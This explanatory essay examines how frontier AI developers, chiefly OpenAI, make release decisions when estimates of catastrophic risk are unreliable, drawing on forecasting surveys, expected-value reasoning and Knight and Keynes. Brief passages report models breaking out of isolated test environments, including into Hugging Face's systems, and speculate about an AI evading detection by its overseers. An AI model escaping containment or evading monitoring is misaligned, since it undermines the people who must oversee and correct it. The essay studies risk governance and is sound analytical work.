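# How AI developers decide on release when estimates of catastrophic risk are unreliable

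## Release decisions and the role of a risk estimate

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose AI models, programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write software, answer scientific questions or work through long tasks on a computer. A company that trains the most capable of these models and decides who may use them is called a frontier developer, or developer for short. Before a new model goes into use, the developer has to judge whether its dangers are acceptable. Many of those dangers, such as wrong answers and leaked data, are familiar, and experience with earlier models gives the developer some idea of how often they occur. A few are catastrophic. A model might help someone build a biological weapon, or attack the computers that run a power grid, causing mass deaths or vast economic damage. No AI model has yet caused harm on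 that scale, and published estimates of the probability that one will vary widely, but the developer must still choose whether to release the model or withhold it.

### Kinds of release

A release makes a model available to a small or large group of users. The developer's own staff usually come first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safety measures from 18 November 2026, separates research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before a model moves on. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model that staff use in their daily work can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI regards the step to internal use as a large change in the danger. The developer may then give access to selected outsiders, such as security researchers it has vetted, and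 later to the general public, who use the model through an app or website while the model itself stays on computers that the developer controls.

In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, points out that nobody can recall the weights afterwards and that users can get round the built-in protections, for instance by training the model a little further. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed models.

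With every other kind of release, the developer can switch the model off, narrow access or add a filter. How much this helps depends on how soon someone notices a problem. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. But on 20 September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours.

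Switching a model off also does not undo harm already done. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, so there was no public access to withdraw. Switching a model off would help even less in catastrophic cases, almost by definition, because OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for dangers where the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Withdrawing the model afterwards might still prevent another catastrophe.

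### How OpenAI decides

Several developers have written down how they make these decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies and lists recurring features, including rules on when to test and when to halt development. The details differ from policy to policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a fairly full example, covers dangers of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

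That is a high threshold, and OpenAI uses a lower one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It requires only that a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The framework did not replace the older document, which OpenAI (2026) described at the time as still the foundation of its approach.

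OpenAI first runs each new frontier model through automated tests. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger protection or a halt. OpenAI has set thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. For example, a model reaches a threshold if it could give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Each area has a lower level, "High", and an upper level, "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate protection before release, and one that reaches Critical needs it during development as well.

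OpenAI's testers try to find out how dangerous the model can be. They use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best supporting software they have. If OpenAI means to publish the weights, they should also train the model further, as an attacker would. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Where the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order what it calls deep dives, which may be attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, or tests by outside evaluators.

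If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI turns to safeguards, the measures that limit the harm it can do. OpenAI can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, or limit access to users it trusts. If the model might itself act harmfully, OpenAI can restrict its permissions and have other systems monitor its actions. Staff then write a report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk.

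Safeguards leave some danger. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers, given ten attempts, still got past them about half the time. Developers respond by using several layers of safeguards, so that one failure need not be catastrophic, but each layer costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. Someone therefore has to decide when the remaining danger is small enough for release.

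At OpenAI, the final decision on release belongs to leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive names. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, first reads the reports and makes a recommendation. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose further safeguards or a narrower release. Leadership then decides and accepts the remaining risk. The group has limited independence, because leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without it. OpenAI notes that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and only the board can reverse leadership's decision.

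External checks on release decisions are mostly voluntary so far. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies gaps in British law, which does not define acceptable risk or provide any power to stop a release. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each applies its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. In California, a panel convened by the governor has proposed that state officials should be able to order an emergency shutdown, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems for independent evaluation,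 with public reports to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra did so well in early tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned for government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, which no earlier OpenAI model had done, and set out stronger safeguards for release.

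OpenAI did this under its April 2025 framework (Version 2), although it had written there that it expected to revise the framework before any model got that far. A revision is under way, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the existing framework as current practice, so Version 2 appears to remain in force.

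### What a probability would settle

Most industries that manage dangerous products would have put a number on the risk by this stage, at least roughly. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026), and a risk manager compares the result with a limit set beforehand. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it gives no figure for the probability or for the acceptable level. The tiers it uses for its estimates describe what a model can do, and it decides whether a model has reached one by a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

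To see what is missing, suppose that the developer did have a number. The standard way to use it is to calculate an expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Let *G* be the gain from releasing the model, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *p* the probability that the release causes one. Set the value of holding the model back at zero. Then

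expected value of release = *G* − *p* × *L*

and release pays only as long as *p* is smaller than *G* / *L*. That ratio is the break-even probability. If release gains 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 100,000, the break-even probability is 1 in 100,000. (If the catastrophe also wipes out the gain, it is 1 in 100,001, which changes nothing in practice.)

Now suppose that one careful analyst puts the probability at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000.

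| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected value of release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | +0.9 | Release |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | −99 | Hold back |

Both analysts think a catastrophe is very unlikely, but their estimates lead to opposite decisions. If the developer holds back and the lower estimate is right, it forgoes 0.9 units. If it releases and the higher estimate is right, the expected loss is much larger, at 99 units.

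Averaging the two estimates does not help much. A developer that gave them equal weight would arrive at a probability of about 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the break-even value, so it should not release. To justify release, it would have to give the higher estimate a weight below about 0.9%, and somebody would have to defend that weight, which is itself a probability.

The same problem affects smaller decisions, such as whether to add a safeguard that costs 0.2 units and halves the probability of catastrophe. The safeguard is worth adding if the probability without it is above 1 in 250,000. That threshold also lies between the two estimates, so they lead to opposite decisions.

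Disagreement about the probability does not always affect the decision. If a release is worth $1 billion and the worst outcome is a loss of $200 billion, which OpenAI would already class as severe harm, the break-even probability is 1 in 200, and both analysts would favour release. If the loss were ten million times the gain, both would oppose it. The choice of estimate changes the decision only when the break-even probability lies between the two estimates, which can easily happen when they differ by a factor of a thousand.

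The relevant probability is the marginal risk, which is the probability of catastrophe that the release adds. If other models already let people do the same harm, the marginal risk may be small even though the danger is large. The break-even probability also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The developer collects much of the gain, while a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people, so a developer that counted only its own losses would calculate a higher break-even probability than the public would.

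Someone who decides by expected value and releases a model is assuming that the probability of catastrophe is below the break-even point, even if no one has written that down. It isn't clear that developers decide this way. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks contains an expected-value calculation, and leadership has to approve or refuse a release with or without a probability estimate.

Developers who release a model without a reliable risk estimate might be making a rough calculation in private or following their commercial interest. Or they might be doing what the economist John Maynard Keynes thought people generally do in this position, which is to assume that the present will last, trust the prevailing opinion and act as others act. It is an open question whether those assumptions are a safe basis for releasing a model when the harm might be impossible to reverse.

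## Why estimates of catastrophic AI risk are unreliable

The two analysts in the example above disagreed by a factor of a thousand. Real forecasters have disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred, even after spending months trying to persuade one another. They had little evidence to settle the disagreement, since AI has never caused a catastrophe and nobody has a tested theory of how it would.

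### What experts and forecasters estimate

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive argument. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually well in the past. According to the institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%. The median superforecaster put it at 1%. (The median is the middle answer, with half the group above it and half below.)

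Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, report the figures for AI alone in their critical essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less.

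The institute later brought together 22 people it had picked for their disagreement about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group put it at 0.12%, about 167 times lower. This selection probably made the gap wider than it would be in a typical group of experts.

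In 2025 the institute began a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so a developer that relied on one expert would still face about half of the variation.

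The newest figures, from May and June 2026, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and cover two sizes of disaster. The larger is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute asked about it under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The smaller disaster is an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses about the same death toll but a damage threshold a hundred times lower.

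| Year of survey | Who answered | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 | Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 2023 | Sceptics, mainly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 2026 | Experts, assuming slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
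| 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| 2026 | Experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
| 2026 | Superforecasters | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% |

The rows measure different things, so the 2026 figures don't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022. The form of a question also affects what its answers mean. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first LEAP report because it had presented the answers to one question as plain probabilities, when it had asked respondents to predict other people's judgement.

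A developer also can't use any of these figures as the *p* in its own decision, because they cover all AI systems over several decades. If the 10% risk by 2100 came entirely from 1,000 equally dangerous releases, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000. With 100 releases, each risk would be about 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows how many releases there will be, and a few of them will probably carry most of the danger.

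A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no baseline. Astronomers can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, and then how much a defence would help. But AI exists only because people build it, and they try to make it controllable partly because customers want a product that does what they ask. A forecast of AI risk therefore includes a guess about everyone's future precautions, whereas a developer needs to know the marginal risk of its own release.

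### Three possible sources of a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic that a probability is right only by basing it on past frequencies, a theory, or their own judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

To estimate a driver's risk of an accident, an insurer looks at how often similar drivers have had accidents. Statisticians call this group of drivers the reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to estimate this way. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so anyone estimating whether Greece would leave had to use looser comparisons, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and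 accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

This objection is somewhat weaker for the harms that developers' policies cover, because past cyberattacks and attempts to make biological weapons give forecasters a starting point. But those attackers had no help from a highly capable AI model, and forecasters have to estimate the effect of that help.

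A good theory can make up for a lack of historical cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases. They can extend that relationship to large asteroids, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern it, and no comparable law relates the frequency of small incidents to that of large ones. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need. Even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

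The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Participants in the 2022 tournament used few quantitative models in their written reasons, especially on what would happen once powerful AI existed. They speculated that AI might persuade the people who run critical systems, or might seek resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it gives one person's estimate more authority than another's.

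Narayanan and Kapoor test whether a forecaster's record on other questions could justify trusting their estimate of catastrophic risk. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. That forecaster reports 1% both for an event with a probability of 1 in a million and for an event with a probability of 1 in 200. The test is how many forecasts it would take to show that this forecaster is worse than the other.

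If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only about 1% of events. One common scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, their scores differ by an average of about 0.01 on those events, and so by around 0.0001 over all events. Luck changes individual scores by far more than that, so it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to be confident which forecaster is better. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it takes about a trillion.

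Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this encourages uncertain forecasters to give the higher end of their range. They also expect people who fear AI to be more likely to take up AI research or forecasting. Both effects would raise estimates, but nobody has measured by how much, and their essay does not cover possible reasons for underestimation.

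Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about governments, which they think owe citizens a justification for restricting their actions. They allow that forecasts may be useful to companies. But a company has no more past catastrophes to base an estimate on than a government has, and no better theory. It does know more about its own model, but mostly about what the model can do in tests, and that is far from enough to estimate the probability of mass deaths.

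### How accurate forecasters have been

Predictions about AI's abilities are easier to check than predictions of extinction, and so far they have tended to be too low. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants, and superforecasters in particular, underestimated AI progress. Models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. The Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

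One surprise is weak evidence of bias, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but several in the same direction are stronger evidence. Later forecasts also look cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panellists how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best figure when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

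Underestimating what AI can do is not the same as underestimating its dangers, because safeguards may improve too. Still, the experts' own answers connect the two. They put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Treat those as the only two possibilities, and suppose that someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The overall risk is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

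If the chance of rapid progress is really 60%, the same calculation gives an overall risk of 6.8%. So an expert who underestimates the chance of rapid progress may also underestimate the overall risk, even if both conditional estimates are right.

The two groups' past accuracy doesn't show which one to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insisted on using the tournament's numbers to prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because earlier research had found forecasting specialists more accurate than subject experts. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions, which covered other risks as well as AI.

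### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

These errors are also a reason to write numbers down. Because participants had given probabilities for well-defined events with dates, the institute could show that they had underestimated AI progress. If they had only called a gold medal "unlikely", they could have claimed afterwards that they had never ruled it out. Numbers make forecasters accountable when a question has an answer within a few years. The benefit is smaller for extinction by 2100, but a number can still reveal that a forecaster's beliefs are inconsistent.

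Another reply is that people who must act have to use whatever estimates they can get. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA about the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that risk managers routinely use imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert opinion, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The comparison is limited because the Challenger engineers knew the shuttle and its parts far better than anyone knows how an AI model might cause mass deaths. But a developer must still act on the estimates available, because holding a model back is also a decision.

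It is also unclear why unreliable estimates should count against restrictions on AI development rather than for them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject such restrictions, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader wanted policies that would also help if it were high.

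Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer the reader's objection by saying that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify it. This principle assigns the burden of proof, and someone could reject it without disputing anything they say about forecasts. As far as the evidence goes, the objection seems right to me. If nobody can estimate the risk of a release, that alone supports neither releasing the model nor withholding it.

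### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A developer that releases a model is more likely to claim that the risk is tiny than that it is 10%, and tiny estimates have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

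P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report gives P(X|A), but the person who has to decide needs P(X).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise calculation that lowered the report's figure to 1 in a trillion would make almost no difference.

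A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals also don't retract every flawed paper. The flaw can be in the theory, the model that applies it, or the arithmetic. In 1954, American physicists underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15.

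Safety arguments for particle colliders give a closer parallel. Before an American collider opened in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and an influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far above the stated risk. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would exist to observe it. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year. The formula needs the term P(X|not A) because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

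The effect is most extreme when the stated probability is close to zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist involved in the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument meant a 1 in 10 billion chance of disaster, the risk from that possibility alone would be 10⁻¹⁴, which is 10²⁶ times the physicist's figure.

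A mistake in a risk estimate could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower. If the stated risk is 1 in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower, so correcting almost any error raises the estimate. For a stated risk of 10%, the correction is small and could go either way. The formula therefore matters much more for a developer's claim that a release is nearly free of risk than for the higher survey figures. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that their method is wrong, the report's estimate of 1 in a billion should rise to about 1 in 10 million.

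For AI, the flaw might be a dangerous ability that testers missed or a safeguard that fails in practice. OpenAI's July 2026 incident began with a similar flaw, the false premise that the test environment was closed. Suppose a release's break-even probability is 1 in 100,000 and the developer argues that the risk is 1 in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, just enough to reverse the decision. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 100, the total risk is about ten times the break-even probability.

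A developer can make its risk estimate more reliable by finding several independent arguments for it. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and Earth's survival of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays would show that charged black holes are harmless. If they had no charge either, dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. A developer might similarly argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would block the ability if the model had it, and that monitoring would catch whatever the safeguards missed. This helps much less if all three arguments depend on the same tests.

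Nobody can measure the two extra numbers in the formula, P(not A) and P(X|not A). Narayanan and Kapoor take this as further evidence that forecasts of AI risk are guesses. Ord and colleagues consider even crude values useful, because they show when a reassuring figure is too low to believe. Both views can be right, because the formula can discredit an estimate of 1 in a billion without providing a reliable replacement.

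### Estimates built from scenarios

Some researchers hope to get better estimates by making the guesswork more systematic. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with AI, which is a problem even before anyone tries to assign probabilities. They divide catastrophes into events that have happened, events that someone has imagined, and events that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who rely on past records cover only the first group. The researchers propose writing detailed scenarios, which moves events from the third group to the second, and having insurance specialists estimate the risk of each one.

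The American government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and radioactive material, and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to help design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway to it.

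In one process for estimating catastrophic risk, a team writes a scenario, and a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency combines these estimates with others for events that have already occurred, publishes the result and commissions the next scenario. Keeping the two groups apart is meant to stop a vivid scenario from inflating the estimate of its probability, since the underwriters are free to decide that it would almost never happen.

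The core of the mathematics is simple. If λ is the expected number of events per year and ξ the average loss from each, then

expected annual loss = λ × ξ

A scenario that underwriters expect once in 10,000 years, with a loss of $50 billion, adds $5 million a year to the expected loss. The agency adds up the expected losses from all the scenarios. An analyst who writes no scenarios might still have, say, a 20% chance of thinking of this one. On average, that analyst would leave out $4 million a year of the expected loss from this scenario.

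Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it compares the analyst with the scenario process, not with the truth. If the underwriters' figure of once in 10,000 years is wrong, the $4 million is wrong too. The Atlanta exercise offers little help here, because insurers mainly had to estimate losses, which they could work out from buildings, businesses and medical costs in the area. How often someone will use AI to carry out an attack is much harder to estimate, and underwriters have no claims from AI catastrophes to consult. They would have to rely largely on judgement, the source that Narayanan and Kapoor trust least.

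The paper acknowledges that underwriters can't check their estimates against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Its model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes they average out to zero. If underwriters all shared a mistaken belief about AI, their errors would not cancel, and repeating the process with the same people would not reveal the problem.

The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent events, but one new method of attack could lead to several attacks in a row, and a failed power grid could bring down transport and financial markets. Carpenter and colleagues think a more complicated model could account for these links. They see no way to rule out events that nobody has imagined, and they warn that a team with a long list of scenarios may become overconfident that the list is complete. An AI system trying to avoid detection might favour actions that its overseers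 had not thought of.

*Dark Speculation* proposes a process but does not estimate the risk from AI. Its scenarios might still help a developer. Writing out the subway attack step by step shows where someone could interrupt it, for example when the terrorist asks the model for a suitable molecule or tries to get into a laboratory. A developer could block the request for a molecule without knowing whether the attack would otherwise happen once in a hundred years or once in a million.

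## Uncertainty that cannot be given a number

An underwriter may be unable to say whether a subway attack would happen once in a hundred years or once in a million years. Records that would support an estimate may exist, but the underwriter has too few of them. Or everything known about such attacks may be consistent with both figures and most of those in between, in which case no amount of skill could produce a single number.

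A probability may be known, it may be poorly estimated, or the evidence may not determine one at all. The probability of rolling a six with a fair die is known to be 1 in 6. An insurer with a few years of records from a few dozen warehouses has only a poor estimate of the yearly chance of fire, but more such records would improve it. The social theorist Jon Elster gave an example in which more records would not help. A political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

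### Knight and Keynes

Two economists published the classic accounts of probabilities that the evidence doesn't determine, both in 1921. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from records. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can put such a group together.

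Knight wanted to explain business profit. A champagne maker loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so it can include the loss in its price, as it does wages. An insurer that covers enough buildings can turn fires into a steady cost too. A manufacturer considering a factory extension can't do this. The manufacturer can estimate how the extension will turn out and has some feeling for how likely that estimate is to be right, but there are too few similar extensions to check that feeling against. Knight saw this as a difference of degree, because no two buildings are exactly alike and hardly any decision lacks every basis for comparison.

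Knight also conceded that a person facing a single, isolated case acts the same way whether or not the probability is measurable, because they turn their opinion into a fraction anyway and act on that. Measurement helps mainly when cases repeat, as when an insurer pools the risk of many fires. A developer can't pool catastrophes, and even a well-founded probability of 1 in 1,000 would leave it with only one outcome. Knight's distinction therefore matters less for a one-off decision than it first seems to.

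Keynes (1921) doubts the numbers for a reason that does not depend on repetition. *A Treatise on Probability* treats probability as a relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion, namely the degree to which the evidence makes it rational to believe the conclusion. New evidence therefore gives a new probability rather than correcting the old one.

For Keynes, a probability could be unknown only in the sense that someone had the evidence but lacked the skill to see what it supported. He rejected the idea of a hidden number that more evidence would reveal. Learning more can even make it impossible to give a number. The historian Edward Gibbon used mortality tables to calculate how long he could expect to live. If a doctor had then examined him, his prospects would have looked better or worse, but he could no longer have calculated his life expectancy to within a week. A developer that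 borrowed a risk figure for AI models in general would be in much the same position after testing its own model.

Keynes thought that most probabilities have no number. Certain marks on a picture make it more likely that a particular artist painted it, but it is meaningless to say that they make it twice as likely. He also thought that some probabilities can't be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. He compared this to similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco than one in blue calfskin. But there may be no answer to whether it is more like the blue morocco book, which shares its leather, or a red calfskin one, which shares its colour.

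He pictured probabilities as points on paths that run from impossibility to certainty. All numerical probabilities lie on a single path, and non-numerical ones lie on others. Two probabilities can be compared only if some path passes through both. Adding a favourable fact to the evidence moves a conclusion along its path towards certainty, so it makes sense to call the conclusion "more likely than before". Two conclusions that rest on different kinds of evidence may lie on separate paths.

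People put prices on almost anything, and the scenario method of Carpenter and colleagues relies on underwriters to do so. Keynes thought this practice counted against the idea that every probability can be measured. On 23 August 1912, underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, were charging 60% of the sum insured for cover against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency, 30% against Taft and 20% against Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal cover against each man would keep 10% of the sum insured whoever won, even if the individual rates were arbitrary. A premium shows only that the underwriter thinks the probability is lower than the rate charged. If that upper limit is well below the break-even probability, it is still enough to decide on a release.

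Another of his examples is a court case from 1911. A newspaper's readers had narrowed a beauty contest to 50 women, from whom a theatre manager would choose 12. One of the 50 sued because she did not get a fair chance to attend the final selection. A judge in the Court of Appeal put the average chance of being chosen at about one in four, and the court let the jury's award of £100 stand. Keynes pointed out that this estimate ignored two relevant pieces of evidence, the manager's taste and the fact that the woman had come first in her district.

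Spreading a survey's estimate of catastrophic risk evenly over all future releases ignores evidence in the same way. The court could accept a rough answer because it had to compensate somebody, but a rough answer is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model.

### Weight of evidence

Two probabilities can be equal although one rests on far more evidence. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its "weight". Evidence for or against a claim adds to the weight, while the probability depends on the balance between the two.

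Take an urn with black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and treat every proportion as equally likely at the start. If someone draws *n* balls, putting each one back, and *w* of them are white, then

probability that the next ball is white = (*w* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Before any draws, this is 1/2. After 100 draws with 50 white balls, it is 51/102, which is still 1/2, but the figure now rests on a hundred observations. The difference appears when one more white ball comes out. With no earlier draws, that ball would raise the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. After the hundred draws, it raises it to 52/103, or about 50.5%. (Keynes objected to using this formula for generalisations about the world, where nobody has grounds to treat every proportion as equally likely.)

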